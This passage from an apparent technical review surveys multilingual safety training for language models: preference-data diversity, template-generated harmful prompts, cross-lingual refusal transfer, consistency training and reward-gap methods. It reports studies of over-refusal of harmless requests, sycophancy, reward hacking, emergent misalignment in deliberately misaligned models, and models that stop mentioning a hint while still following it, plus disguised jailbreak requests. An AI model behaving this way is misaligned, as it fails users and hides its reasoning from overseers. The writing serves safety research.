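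Annotators can only choose among the answers they are shown. If all four answers about ageing parents stress setting limits, someone who puts duty first has to pick the least bad, and the data will record a preference for setting limits. Zhang and colleagues found that when models wrote four answers independently, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included one that stressed security. Asking for all four at once, with diverse values, raised the shares to 60% and 53%.

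They then tried to train models towards each kind of value, using a judge model to choose the preferred answers. Models fine-tuned on independently written candidates beat the originals only about as often as expected by chance, while those fine-tuned on the diverse candidates won roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the English answers of 21 models matched only 41% of people's preferences. This figure probably overstates the mismatch, because their main analysis left out every case where someone chose the ordinary answer from a Llama model. People chose that answer 35% of the time in India and 61% of the time in the United States.

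*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats disagreement very differently. This NVIDIA dataset has 40,476 comparisons, 8,063 of them in 13 languages that include Chinese and Indonesian but not Hindi or Swahili. Three to five people rated each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings closest to each other and dropped the comparison if even those were more than two points apart. Ratings of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2 would become 1, 2 and 2, so the data would no longer show that two people preferred the first answer.

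After this filtering, agreement in the multilingual part was high (weighted kappa of 0.857), partly because of the filter itself. Wang and colleagues also removed potentially unsafe prompts, so the set can't teach a model what to refuse.

Discarding outliers makes sense when they come from misreading or carelessness, as many probably do on coding questions. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that preferences are also subjective, and that treating all disagreement as error loses real differences in values. It recommends choosing annotators who reflect the target population and releasing each person's ratings. That seems right for the question about ageing parents. When a request should clearly be refused, disagreement among annotators is more often a reason to check the translation or rewrite the prompt.

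Keeping every vote doesn't guarantee that the trained model will reflect the split. Suppose a share p of annotators prefers answer A to answer B, and the developer trains on all their votes with DPO. The average loss is lowest when

$$\frac{\rho(A)}{\rho(B)}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

ρ is an answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the frozen copy. If 60% of people prefer A (p = 0.6) and β is 1, the ratio of A's ρ to B's is 1.5, so a model that began by giving both answers equally often would end up choosing A 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the ratio is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the model would choose A about 98% of the time, even though the minority's votes were kept in the data. If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, p becomes 1 and the loss keeps falling however large the ratio grows.

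Collecting preferences from different countries in different languages can make a model's values less consistent. If 60% of French speakers prefer one answer about parents and 60% of Hindi speakers prefer the other, training on each language's own votes can turn a small difference between populations into opposite answers. Pooling the votes and using the same pairs in every language would avoid this, but larger groups would then decide for smaller ones. *MixDPO* (2026) tests a version of DPO that models the strength of preferences, using datasets that include Community Alignment. Such methods may represent disagreement better, but the developer still has to decide which people's preferences to include.

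### Building prompts from templates

Harmful prompts are hard to produce in many languages because a well-trained model often refuses to translate them. Neuwinger and colleagues avoid these refusals by removing the harmful part before translating. One of their examples starts from an English request for a message encouraging students to join in bullying a classmate.

1. A generator model, Gemma-4-31B, replaces the shortest phrases that make the prompt harmful with labelled slots. The example becomes a request for a message encouraging some group to join in some activity against some victim.
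2. A judge model from another developer, GPT-OSS-120B, checks that this frame makes sense by itself. If it fails, the generator tries again up to twice.
3. The generator translates the frame and leaves the slots alone. The judge checks the meaning, the language and the position of the slots, and the generator repairs only the phrases that fail. It also writes two paraphrases, which makes three templates per prompt in each language.
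4. The generator fills the slots in three ways. A generic German version is about football fans harassing a referee. A local version names the Identitarian Movement, a far-right group, and uses a far-right insult for naturalised Germans. A benign version could ask students to join in a classmate's birthday party.
5. The judge decides separately whether each finished prompt is harmful, coherent, well written and faithful to the frame, and a program combines the decisions. An earlier judge that gave a single verdict sometimes explained that a prompt was harmful and then labelled it harmless.

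The local details come from a list of groups, events and institutions for each language. Gemma wrote the lists and a Gemini model checked them, but people reviewed only the lists for the few languages they had used to develop the method. Another open model, Olmo-3-7B, refused all five generic German versions of the example but wrote the message for the far-right group. After training on the new data, it refused that version too.

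Neuwinger and colleagues expanded 2,500 English prompts into about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. They put all versions of 2,000 original prompts in the training set and all versions of the other 500 in the test set. Benign twins were evidently harder to write than harmful prompts. The judge rejected nearly half of the benign candidates, often because they were still unsafe, but only about 1% of the harmful prompts.

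Safety experts made 600 judgments on a sample of the prompts. They rated the prompts 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness on average, but accepted only 65% of the benign labels, compared with 91% of the harmful ones. Benign twins with doubtful labels could do more damage in training than in a test, because they could teach the model to help with requests that an expert would question. Neuwinger and colleagues reduce this risk by marking benign prompts that need a partial answer and having a judge verify the example answers. With only one or two reviewers per language, the human check can't show which languages have the most bad labels.

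Local versions are also not matched variants. For example, the Swiss German version of a prompt about refusing to hire older people was about refusing to hire asylum seekers. A model should refuse both prompts, so the new one is useful training data, but a difference between the two answers could come from the change of group as well as the change of language.

### What the template data changed

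Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned several models on refusals, benign answers and general instructions. They then applied DPO to pairs of answers sampled from the fine-tuned model, so the second stage targeted mistakes the model was actually making. The table gives the results for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, in percent.

| Measure | Before | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
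| Unsafe answers, HarmBench | 15.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Unsafe answers, WildGuardMix | 10.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Benign twins refused, HarmBench | 4.5 | 14.1 | 5.3 |
| Benign twins refused, WildGuardMix | 7.4 | 6.8 | 2.6 |
| Prompts refused, OR-Bench | 4.6 | 35.7 | 24.8 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 84.0 | 67.9 | 68.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.0 | 65.2 | 63.6 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the unsafe answers but tripled refusals of the HarmBench twins, and DPO reversed nearly all of that increase. On OR-Bench, a separate test of over-refusal, the final model still refused about a quarter of the prompts, five times as many as before. That may be less serious than it looks, because a judge model rated around 20% of the prompts as harmful, which a perfect model would refuse. The overall refusal rate doesn't show whether the prompts Llama refused were the harmful ones.

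Llama's mathematics score fell from 84.0 to 68.5, a loss that is harder to accept in a general assistant. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general instruction data in their mix caused the drop. If they are right, better data might avoid much of it.

The trade-offs differed in other models. In the original Apertus-8B, unsafe answers on HarmBench fell from 10.3% to 1.4%, and refusals of benign twins also fell, from 10.3% to 6.3%. In Olmo-3-7B, unsafe answers fell from 21.5% to 2.9%, but refusals of benign twins rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. Both models scored lower in mathematics. A developer therefore can't assume that a data set that worked on one model will produce the same balance between safety and unnecessary refusals in another, even with the same training procedure.

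The models improved nearly as much in languages missing from the training data, so developers could reasonably ask how many languages they need to include.

### When English examples are enough

Krasnodębska and colleagues tested this with two Llama 3.1 models whose refusal behaviour other developers had removed. They trained each with DPO on preference pairs in different sets of languages, then measured unsafe answers in all 12 languages. The lower-resource languages were Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

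| Languages in training | Pairs | 8B, all languages | 70B, all languages | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.4% | 67.9% | 68.7% |
| English | 2,889 | 2.5% | 5.1% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource | 17,334 | 3.2% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 3.5% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

In Krasnodębska and colleagues' figures, training on all 12 languages worked best only for the larger of the two models, although they write that it worked best for both. The 8B model did slightly better when trained on English alone, but it then often answered in the wrong language. Its share of replies in the correct language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian.

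The 70B model replied in the right language almost every time, so its results are easier to interpret. English-only training met a 2% limit on unsafe answers in five of the six high-resource languages but in none of the six lower-resource ones. After this training, 19.8% of answers in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak were still unsafe. Training on all 12 languages met the limit in every language.

Some of that advantage may come from quantity, since the full set has 12 times as many pairs as the English one. A fairer test would use the same number of pairs in both sets. The starting point also favours English training, because these models had learned to refuse before someone removed the behaviour. English training may have restored an ability that already worked across languages, which would be easier than creating one.

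The same study trained the 8B model on one language at a time. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that refusals transfer better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Spanish and Portuguese. After training in Spanish, for example, the model gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of Portuguese prompts but 23.8% of Latvian ones. Relatedness explains only part of the pattern, though. The unsafe answer rate in Slovak was 1.9% after training in French, compared with 6.1% after Czech and 8.5% after Polish, which are both much closer to Slovak. After training in Latvian, the rate was 18.0% in Lithuanian, its nearest relative in the study, but 12.3% in French. For most of the languages, English was the best single language to train on. A developer who can add only one more language should test several candidates instead of automatically picking the closest relative.

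Training a model's political opinions in English seems to carry over well to other large Western European languages. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) used DPO on statements from English-language party manifestos to push two small models to the left or the right, then asked them about policy in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Opinions shifted almost uniformly across the five languages, with few significant differences.

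That helps a developer who wants the same values everywhere, but it makes adjusting a single language harder because the change is likely to spread. It also suggests that the country-specific models trained in English might keep their new values in other major languages. Weeber and colleagues think languages with less training text are also unlikely to differ from English, but they tested only high-resource Western languages, so this is still a guess for Hindi or Swahili.

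Safety fine-tuning can have unpredictable effects even in a high-resource language such as Italian. *AI Safety Lost in Translation* (Wu and Brandao, 2026) compared English-only and English-Italian supervised fine-tuning on small Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models. English-only training sometimes failed to improve safety in Italian and made some models worse. Adding Italian examples did not reliably fix this, and bilingual fine-tuning repeatedly did worse than other remedies. Safety instructions in the prompt generally helped.

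Wu and Brandao used only supervised fine-tuning, whereas the studies with smoother transfer used DPO, which also shows the model what to avoid. That may explain some of the difference, but the models and data differed too. On this evidence, English examples are a sensible first step for high-resource languages, as long as the developer then tests each language. Low-resource languages usually need their own examples, which have to teach the model both to refuse and to reply in the language.

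### Translating the reasoning as well

For a model that reasons before answering, developers must also choose how to handle the reasoning text in its training examples. In a small project from early 2026, *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, Al Sahili fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reasons in the user's language, starting from about 1,000 English safety examples. The table shows the tentative results, given as the average share of safe answers in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi on two sets of harmful requests.

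| Training data | StrongREJECT | JBB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 57.0% |
| English only | 66.0% | 75.4% |
| Translated prompts, English reasoning | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Translated prompts and reasoning | 82.6% | 84.2% |

In Al Sahili's project, most of the improvement came from translating the prompts. Translating the reasoning as well added only 2.1 points on one test and 1.0 on the other, though Al Sahili concludes that it matters. Differences that small could come from chance or from the automated judge, and results in Hindi did not always follow the pattern. Al Sahili also doesn't report how often the models refused harmless requests. For now, a developer with a limited budget should translate the prompts first, and translate the reasoning only if a test on their own model shows that it helps.

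## Training on pairs of prompts that should get the same answer

Example answers and preference pairs take a lot of work to produce because people or other models have to write a good answer for every form of every request. Consistency training avoids much of this work by using the model's behaviour on one version of a request as the target for its behaviour on another. If the model already declines the snooping request in formal English, that behaviour can be the target for the other versions, so the developer mainly has to supply pairs of prompts.

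Most experiments with this method concern misleading cues and disguised requests, not languages. Researchers turn a clean prompt into an altered one by adding a hint towards a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, or by disguising a harmful request, for example as role-play. The altered prompt could also be a Swahili translation or a voice note, but wherever nobody has tested this, it is only an inference that the method would work. One direct test is Qin and colleagues' self-distillation, which carried English refusals over to other languages.

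### One loss for any change of form

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general loss as

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\big[d\big(f_\theta(x,\tau_1),\,f_\theta(x,\tau_2)\big)\big]$$

Here x is a request, and τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting it, such as typed English and a screenshot. The function f_θ returns what should match, such as the answer's wording, the activations or the refusal rate. The distance d measures how far apart the two results are. The loss is a graded version of the penalty φ that Pres and colleagues proposed. The developer draws pairs for which the relation R holds, and d replaces the yes-or-no relation S.

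This loss requires only agreement, so it is also zero for a model that gives the same wrong answer to every form of the prompt. Most methods therefore treat one prompt, the clean one, as a reference. A frozen copy of the model processes the clean prompt, and training changes only how the model handles the altered one.

### Matching the answers

The simplest version is bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), or output matching, which Chua and colleagues devised against misleading hints. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, describe the procedure. The model answers the clean prompt x before any training. The developer attaches that answer, y, to the altered prompt x̃ and fine-tunes the model on the new pair with the usual loss:

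$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}}=-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x}),\qquad y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)$$

π₀ is the model before training and π_θ is the model in training. The refusal that the model wrote for the typed English request can serve unchanged as the target for a slang version or a screenshot. It can't serve unchanged for the Swahili version, because the model would learn to answer Swahili speakers in English. The developer would have to translate the refusal first, or tell the model to reply to the English prompt in Swahili.

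Irpan and colleagues argue that answers from the model itself also stay up to date, while a stored set can reflect an old policy or the abilities of a weaker model. When they trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to resist misleading hints using answers from the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, compared with 89.1% when they used its own answers. But answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash, only one generation older, did little damage in a similar experiment on disguised requests. Old answers are probably harmful mainly when a much weaker model wrote them.

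### Matching the activations

Irpan and colleagues also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), or activation matching. It has no target answer. It trains the model's internal vectors on the altered prompt to resemble those on the clean one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}}=\mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}\Big[\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,\ell}(\tilde{x})-h_{0,t,\ell}(x)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

h is the vector at token t after layer ℓ, with θ for the model in training and 0 for the frozen copy. The loss averages the squared distance over all layers and over the tokens the two prompts share at the end. Irpan and colleagues first tried matching every position, but training became unstable. If a misleading hint comes before a question, the shared ending is the whole question. If a disguise adds text after the request, little more than the closing markers may match, and the method is weaker.

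The researchers had reason to expect this training to work. When they copied activations from the clean prompt into a small model as it processed the altered prompt, the model resisted the misleading hint 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying them at a single layer gave only 65%, so the researchers trained all layers.

This token matching does not work directly on translations. The snooping request in Swahili has different words in a different order, and usually a different number of tokens, so the seventh English token has no known counterpart in the Swahili prompt. Often the only tokens the two prompts share at the end are the markers that close the user's turn. The model has processed the whole request by then, so a developer could match the vectors at those markers. But those vectors also encode the language, as Martins and Dunn found, and the model needs that information to reply in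 Swahili. Minimising the full distance between the vectors would push the model to lose it. A screenshot raises the same difficulty, because it enters the model as image patches.

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), Gautam, Shah and colleagues match other internal quantities across the two prompts, including attention patterns (how much the model draws on each earlier token). These methods also align the prompts by their shared text, so they would fail on a prompt and its translation.

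### Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash

For their test on disguised requests, Irpan and colleagues used 830 to 1,330 training pairs, depending on the model. The table gives the results, in percent, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning turned off. ClearHarm and WildguardTest contain disguised harmful requests. XSTest and WildJailbreak contain harmless requests that look harmful, so higher scores are better in the last two columns.

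| Training | Unsafe answers, ClearHarm | Unsafe answers, WildguardTest | Benign requests answered, XSTest | Benign requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Output matching | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| Activation matching | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| DPO | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |

Output matching removed nearly all the unsafe answers on ClearHarm, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in the last column. Activation matching removed far fewer unsafe answers but also led to fewer refusals of harmless requests. These refusal rates are rough estimates, since the two harmless sets have only 86 and 105 prompts. The extra refusals may also be avoidable, because every training target was a refusal. Irpan and colleagues left out the harmless examples that developers normally mix in so that they could compare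 the methods alone.

The gap between the methods depends on the model. In Gemma 2 27B, activation matching cut unsafe answers on ClearHarm from 71.3% to 13.5% without lowering the share of harmless requests the model answered, and output matching cut unsafe answers to 3.5%. Using both at once on Gemini gave about the same result as output matching alone. Gautam and colleagues also tried the methods on other problems, such as models that grow erratic when a user keeps rejecting their answers. Output matching helped with this problem, but all the activation-level methods made it worse. For a developer starting on a new kind of variant, output matching is the safer first choice, with harmless requests included in the training data from the beginning.

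### Training on the model's own attempts

Output matching uses a fixed set of answers, so the model practises continuing good text that it might never have begun to write itself. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, have the model answer the altered prompt at every step of training. A frozen copy gets the clean prompt and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that same answer. For token t, the difference is

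$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde{x})-\log\pi_0(y_t\mid y_{<t},x),\qquad y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde{x})$$

where y_{<t} is the answer up to that point. Suppose the model begins a set of spying instructions with a word to which it gives probability 0.5, and the frozen copy gives that word only 0.05. Then δ is 2.3, and training makes the word less likely. Averaged over the model's own answers, δ is the reverse KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical.

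On-policy training reduced sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's wrong answer, from 15.4% to 8.1% on average across three models, while ordinary output matching reduced it to 11.2%. Han and colleagues also trained a separate attacker against each protected model to find ways of disguising harmful requests that still worked. The attacker succeeded on about 12% of harmful requests in one Qwen model and 4% in another after output matching, and on 0% and 1% after on-policy training. Training against sycophancy also lowered the scores of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following, by 15 to 35 points with output matching and by at most about 7 with on-policy training. On-policy training takes more computation because the model has to write new answers throughout.

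The frozen copy's prompt can also add information to the user's prompt, rather than being a plainer version of it. In another experiment, it included a relevant safety fact that the model in training did not get, and the model learned to raise such facts unprompted. For a Swahili request, the added information could be an English translation, but the copy's prompt would also have to ask for a reply in Swahili. Otherwise the copy would give Swahili words a low probability and push the model towards English.

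### Matching how often the model does something

A developer who wants the same decision in five forms doesn't need the same sentences. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, sample many answers to each prompt, label each one for a chosen property, and use reinforcement learning to bring the rates together. In their notation T is 1 if an answer has the property and 0 if not, p is the share of answers to the altered prompt that have it, and p_ref is the share for the reference prompt. Each answer to the altered prompt earns the reward

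$$r=-(p-p_{\text{ref}})\,(T-p)$$

Suppose the model refuses the snooping request in 95% of English samples and 60% of Swahili ones, and T is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A Swahili refusal gets a reward of 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14, and a Swahili answer that gives instructions gets 0.35 × (−0.6) = −0.21. When the Swahili rate reaches 95%, every reward is zero, so the rewards no longer push the model to refuse more often.

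T is a target property in Bu and colleagues' sense, so rate matching is the most natural fit for translations. The reward does not constrain the reply's language, length or tone. Imran and colleagues suggest using rate matching across reasoning languages and formats, though they haven't tested that. They also describe an extension to properties with several values, which could match how often a model agrees with, disagrees with or is neutral about the claim that children must care for ailing parents.

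Their own test compared output matching with rate matching on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, using misleading hints. Output matching worked better on the hint used in training. On five other kinds of hint, the two methods did equally well in Llama, but only rate matching reduced the hints' average effect in GPT-OSS. Output matching's training targets come from prompts without a hint, so they never mention one, and the trained models often stopped mentioning the hint even when it still changed their answers. This would make the hint's influence harder to notice in the model's reasoning. Rate matching mostly avoided this problem, although GPT-OSS mentioned the trained hint less often.

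Rate matching needed only 64 questions, while output matching needed about 2,000 to have a clear effect. But those 64 questions required 16,384 generated answers, because each question had two prompts and each prompt was sampled 128 times. Labeling would be a further problem in other languages. For example, if the judge model mislabels unsafe answers in Telugu as safe, the training will reward some of them.

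A developer can use the method without a clean prompt by pulling all the forms towards their average. For a harmful request, that would be a mistake. If the model refuses 95% of the time in English and 60% of the time in another form, the average is 77.5%, so the model would learn to refuse less often in English. The form with the lowest unsafe-answer rate is a better reference.

### When sameness rewards evasion

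Pres and colleagues warned that a model can become consistent by being evasive. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with political topics in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. The prompts in each of their pairs have the same form but different subjects. For example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique when asked to criticise Christianity, but declined to write a general attack when asked to criticise Islam.

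They found that a model rewarded only for balanced framing learns to hedge and refuse, while one rewarded only for helpfulness adopts whatever slant the prompt invites. They therefore trained on both kinds of prompt, and on the prompts about framing they multiplied the balance score by a helpfulness score, so that a useless answer scored zero however balanced it was. After training on roughly 500 prompts of each kind, Qwen3-14B rose from 20.9% to 61.5% on balance and from 51.6% to 95.1% on helpfulness. The best of the other models they tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%.

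Multiplying the scores should work for the question about parents too. A developer could reward the Swahili answer with one score for covering the same considerations as the English answer, with the same emphasis, multiplied by another for how much it would help the person asking.

### Copying bad behaviour

Consistency training assumes that the reference answer is good. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested what happens when it isn't by applying seven consistency methods to 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave in one of four ways. Some exploited flaws in how a task was scored (reward hacking). Others had learned one narrow bad habit, such as giving risky financial advice, and misbehaved more broadly as a result (emergent misalignment). A third group relied on a coincidental pattern in restaurant reviews, and a fourth confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic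 problems (sycophancy).

Across all seven methods, reward hacking fell in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%. Sycophancy fell in only 25% and rose in most of the others. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in the rate of misbehaviour for the two methods that use pairs of prompts.

| Misbehaviour | Activation matching | Output matching |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
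| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Coincidental patterns | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Africa and Mani prove a condition for when such training makes things worse. It applies to methods that sample several answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score, for instance the one the model was most confident in. Let S be the score of an answer and let M be 1 if the answer is misaligned. What matters is the curve

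$$\eta(s)=P(M=1\mid S=s)$$

If η never falls as the score rises, picking the highest-scoring answer can't reduce misalignment and usually increases it, more so with more samples. If η never rises, the effect is the opposite. Suppose 60% of answers in the higher-scoring half are misaligned and 40% in the lower-scoring half, for an overall rate of 50%. The highest-scoring of three samples comes from the higher half 87.5% of the time, so 57.5% of selected answers are misaligned.

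However, when Africa and Mani measured the curve, it was nearly flat for most combinations of method and misbehaviour, so the condition explains few of the changes they saw. Keeping a single sample, with no selection, often changed behaviour as much as choosing among many. They suspect that training on the model's own text shifts its behaviour in general, and that stable habits persist through this while brittle ones don't. Sycophantic answers followed one template of praise and agreement, whereas reward hacking took many forms. This explanation is plausible but has little direct evidence. A simpler explanation is enough for output matching, because the sycophantic models often gave sycophantic answers to the clean prompts too, and the training reproduced that sycophancy.

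Developers can respond to this objection by making sure the model behaves well before they make it consistent. Irpan and colleagues started from ordinary chat models, whose clean answers were mostly sound, and sycophancy fell in most of their tests. Africa and Mani found that consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in Llama models with no earlier chat training, but left it almost unchanged (−0.2 points) in the chat versions. They still recommend testing for safety afterwards, with good reason, since on a separate test of harmful requests the average score for harmful compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

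### Filtering the clean answers

English is not always the right reference. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B was less safe in English than in translation, so copying its English behaviour into every other language would make it less safe in those languages. The developer therefore has to check each clean answer and keep only the good ones.

For disguised harmful requests, Irpan and colleagues kept a pair only if the model refused the clean prompt and complied with the altered one. This removes bad targets and limits training to pairs where the form changes the model's response. It also leaves a data set in which every target is a refusal. A developer could balance it by adding pairs where the model helps in English but refuses in another form, using benign versions of these requests, such as the request to recover one's own messages.

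How well the filter works depends on the judge's accuracy. Suppose 10% of the clean answers are unsafe, and the judge catches 95% of those and wrongly rejects 2% of the safe ones. After filtering, about 0.6% of the remaining targets are unsafe. If the judge catches only 70%, as it might in a low-resource language, 3.3% are. This is a good reason to take references from a language in which the judge is reliable, even if the model behaves equally well in others.

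Filtering is harder for the question about parents because no answer is simply safe. If the developer accepts any fluent English reply, the training will carry that reply's emphasis into Hindi and Swahili. The judge should instead compare each reply with a written brief that lists the considerations and the weight each deserves.

### Losing useful clues

Training a model to match its answer to the unaltered prompt doesn't help if the altered prompt contains something the model should use. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models with output matching, activation matching, attention matching and rate matching on the same 1,213 questions. A hint such as "I believe the answer is B" came before each question, and about a fifth of the hints were correct. All four methods made the models follow wrong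 hints less. But on questions that the models got wrong without help, correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones, with a difference of at most 7 percentage points.

The objective encourages a model to ignore the hint, whether or not the hint is right, because doing so can minimise the loss. Earlier studies tested only wrong hints, so they missed the drawback of ignoring right ones.

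A model is right to ignore a hint that contains no evidence, such as a bare "I believe the answer is B". But a change of form can carry real information. If a developer pairs a child's voice note with the same words typed by an adult and trains the model to treat them alike, the model may well stop offering the simpler wording or extra care that the child should get. This is an inference, since Gupta and colleagues did not test voices or languages, but the training objective is the same.

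The effect also depended on where the hint appeared in the prompt. In Llama, activation matching removed 82% of the influence of wrong hints placed before the answer options, but only 17% of the influence of equally strong hints placed after them. Rate matching in Llama depended much less on position. Varying the hint's position during training made output matching also work for hints at the end of the prompt, though in Llama it halved the benefit for hints at the start. By analogy, training on requests written wholly in Swahili may not cover an English message whose last sentence is in Swahili, and a model may respond differently to a screenshot placed before the typed question than to one placed after it. A developer should vary the position in training and test positions that the training left out.

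Gupta and colleagues tried to fix output matching by choosing targets based on whether the hint was right. In one version, they used the answer key to correct the model's own answer when the hint was right, and discarded the answer when both it and the hint were wrong. The model followed correct hints a little more than after ordinary output matching, but it also followed wrong ones more. This isn't surprising, since the model couldn't tell from the prompt which hints to trust.

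Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closer to a solution in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*. They used reinforcement learning on two-option questions, each with a claim about which option most people choose. The claim was right exactly half the time, so it gave no information about the answer. They rewarded the model for correct answers and penalized it for following the claim to a wrong one. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 70.1% to 83.3% when the claim was misleading and did not fall when the claim was right. The model kept its accuracy by answering better on its own, so the experiment shows how to teach a model to ignore a worthless cue without harm, but not how to teach it to use a good one.

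### Pairs whose answers should differ

These results suggest adding contrast pairs to the training data, meaning pairs of prompts that look alike but should get different answers. None of these studies has tested this proposal on languages or modalities. The question about secretly recording one's own phone call can serve as an example.

| | Says they are in Germany | Says they are in Texas | Doesn't say where they are |
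|---|---|---|---|
| Asks in German | Explain that it is a crime | Explain that one participant may record | Explain that the law differs, and ask where they are |
| Asks in English | Explain that it is a crime | Explain that one participant may record | Explain that the law differs, and ask where they are |

The two prompts in each column are matched variants, and prompts from different columns form contrast pairs. Across the table, the right answer depends on the user's location, not on the language. Wang and colleagues' principle of making a cue useless for predicting the reward therefore applies here only to the language. A data set with only the German-language prompt from Germany and the English-language prompt from Texas would teach the model that the law depends on the language.

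It isn't enough to reward a model for answering the two halves of a contrast pair differently, because it could do that with two wrong answers. Each half needs its own correct answer:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}\big[d(f_\theta(x,\tau_1),f_\theta(x,\tau_2))\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{contrast}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x_1)-\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x_2)\big]$$

x₁ and x₂ are the two contrasting prompts, y₁ and y₂ are their correct answers, and λ sets how much the contrast pairs count. For the snooping request, x₁ could be the Hindi-English message about reading a partner's messages "chupke se" and x₂ the message about recovering one's own. The loss then falls only if the model refuses the first and helps with the second.

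This may work better than the corrected targets that Gupta and colleagues tried, because a contrast pair puts the deciding fact, such as the country or whose messages they are, in the prompt, where the model can learn from it. Gupta and colleagues also cite earlier work in which preference training taught a model both to resist bad persuasion and to accept good persuasion. Voices are a harder case because they are weak evidence of age, so the contrasting answer there should only add something, such as plainer wording.

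The developer should test contrast pairs that were not in the training data and count a pair as correct only if the model answers both prompts correctly. A model that has learned to ignore every clue could score perfectly on matched variants but would fail this test. The drawback is that people have to write or check the answers to contrast pairs, which loses some of the labor savings that make consistency training attractive. It is not yet clear how many pairs a model would need.

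## Carrying values from one language to others

Consistency training is hard to apply across languages because a prompt and its translation share almost no tokens. Researchers instead compare how strongly the model prefers one answer to another, how it would continue the same piece of text, or a single vector for each prompt. All of these methods use the language in which the model behaves best, usually English, as the standard for the others.

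### Matching the strength of a preference

Machine translations into languages such as Bengali often contain odd phrasing or wrong content, and DPO is sensitive to such noise in its pairs of answers. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, still train on translated pairs, but they take from English how strongly the model should prefer the better answer. They call this strength the reward gap:

$$\text{RG}=\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$$

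As in DPO, x is the prompt, y_w is the safe answer and y_l is the unsafe one, while |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. Dividing by |y| matters because harmful answers are usually longer than refusals, and every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text.

Zhao and colleagues measured the gap in Llama-3.1-8B on 100 prompts translated into five languages. Their failure rate includes both irrelevant and unsafe answers.

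| Language | Reward gap | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 | 9% |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 15% |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 22% |
| Korean | 0.29 | 50% |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 57% |
| Bengali | 0.04 | 55% |

A gap of 1.58 means that the model gives a typical token of the refusal nearly five times the probability of a typical token of the harmful answer. At 0.05 the two are almost equally likely. The gap is only roughly related to how often the model fails. Qwen2.5-7B had a larger gap in Swahili (0.20) than in Bengali (0.14), but it failed on more of the Swahili prompts (98%, against 69% in Bengali). The gap compares two answers that already exist, so it doesn't show whether the model could write a Swahili refusal itself.

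Their method, multilingual reward gap optimization (MPO), minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[(\beta\,\text{RG}^{t}-\text{RG}^{d})^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h^{d}-h^{d}_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2\big]$$

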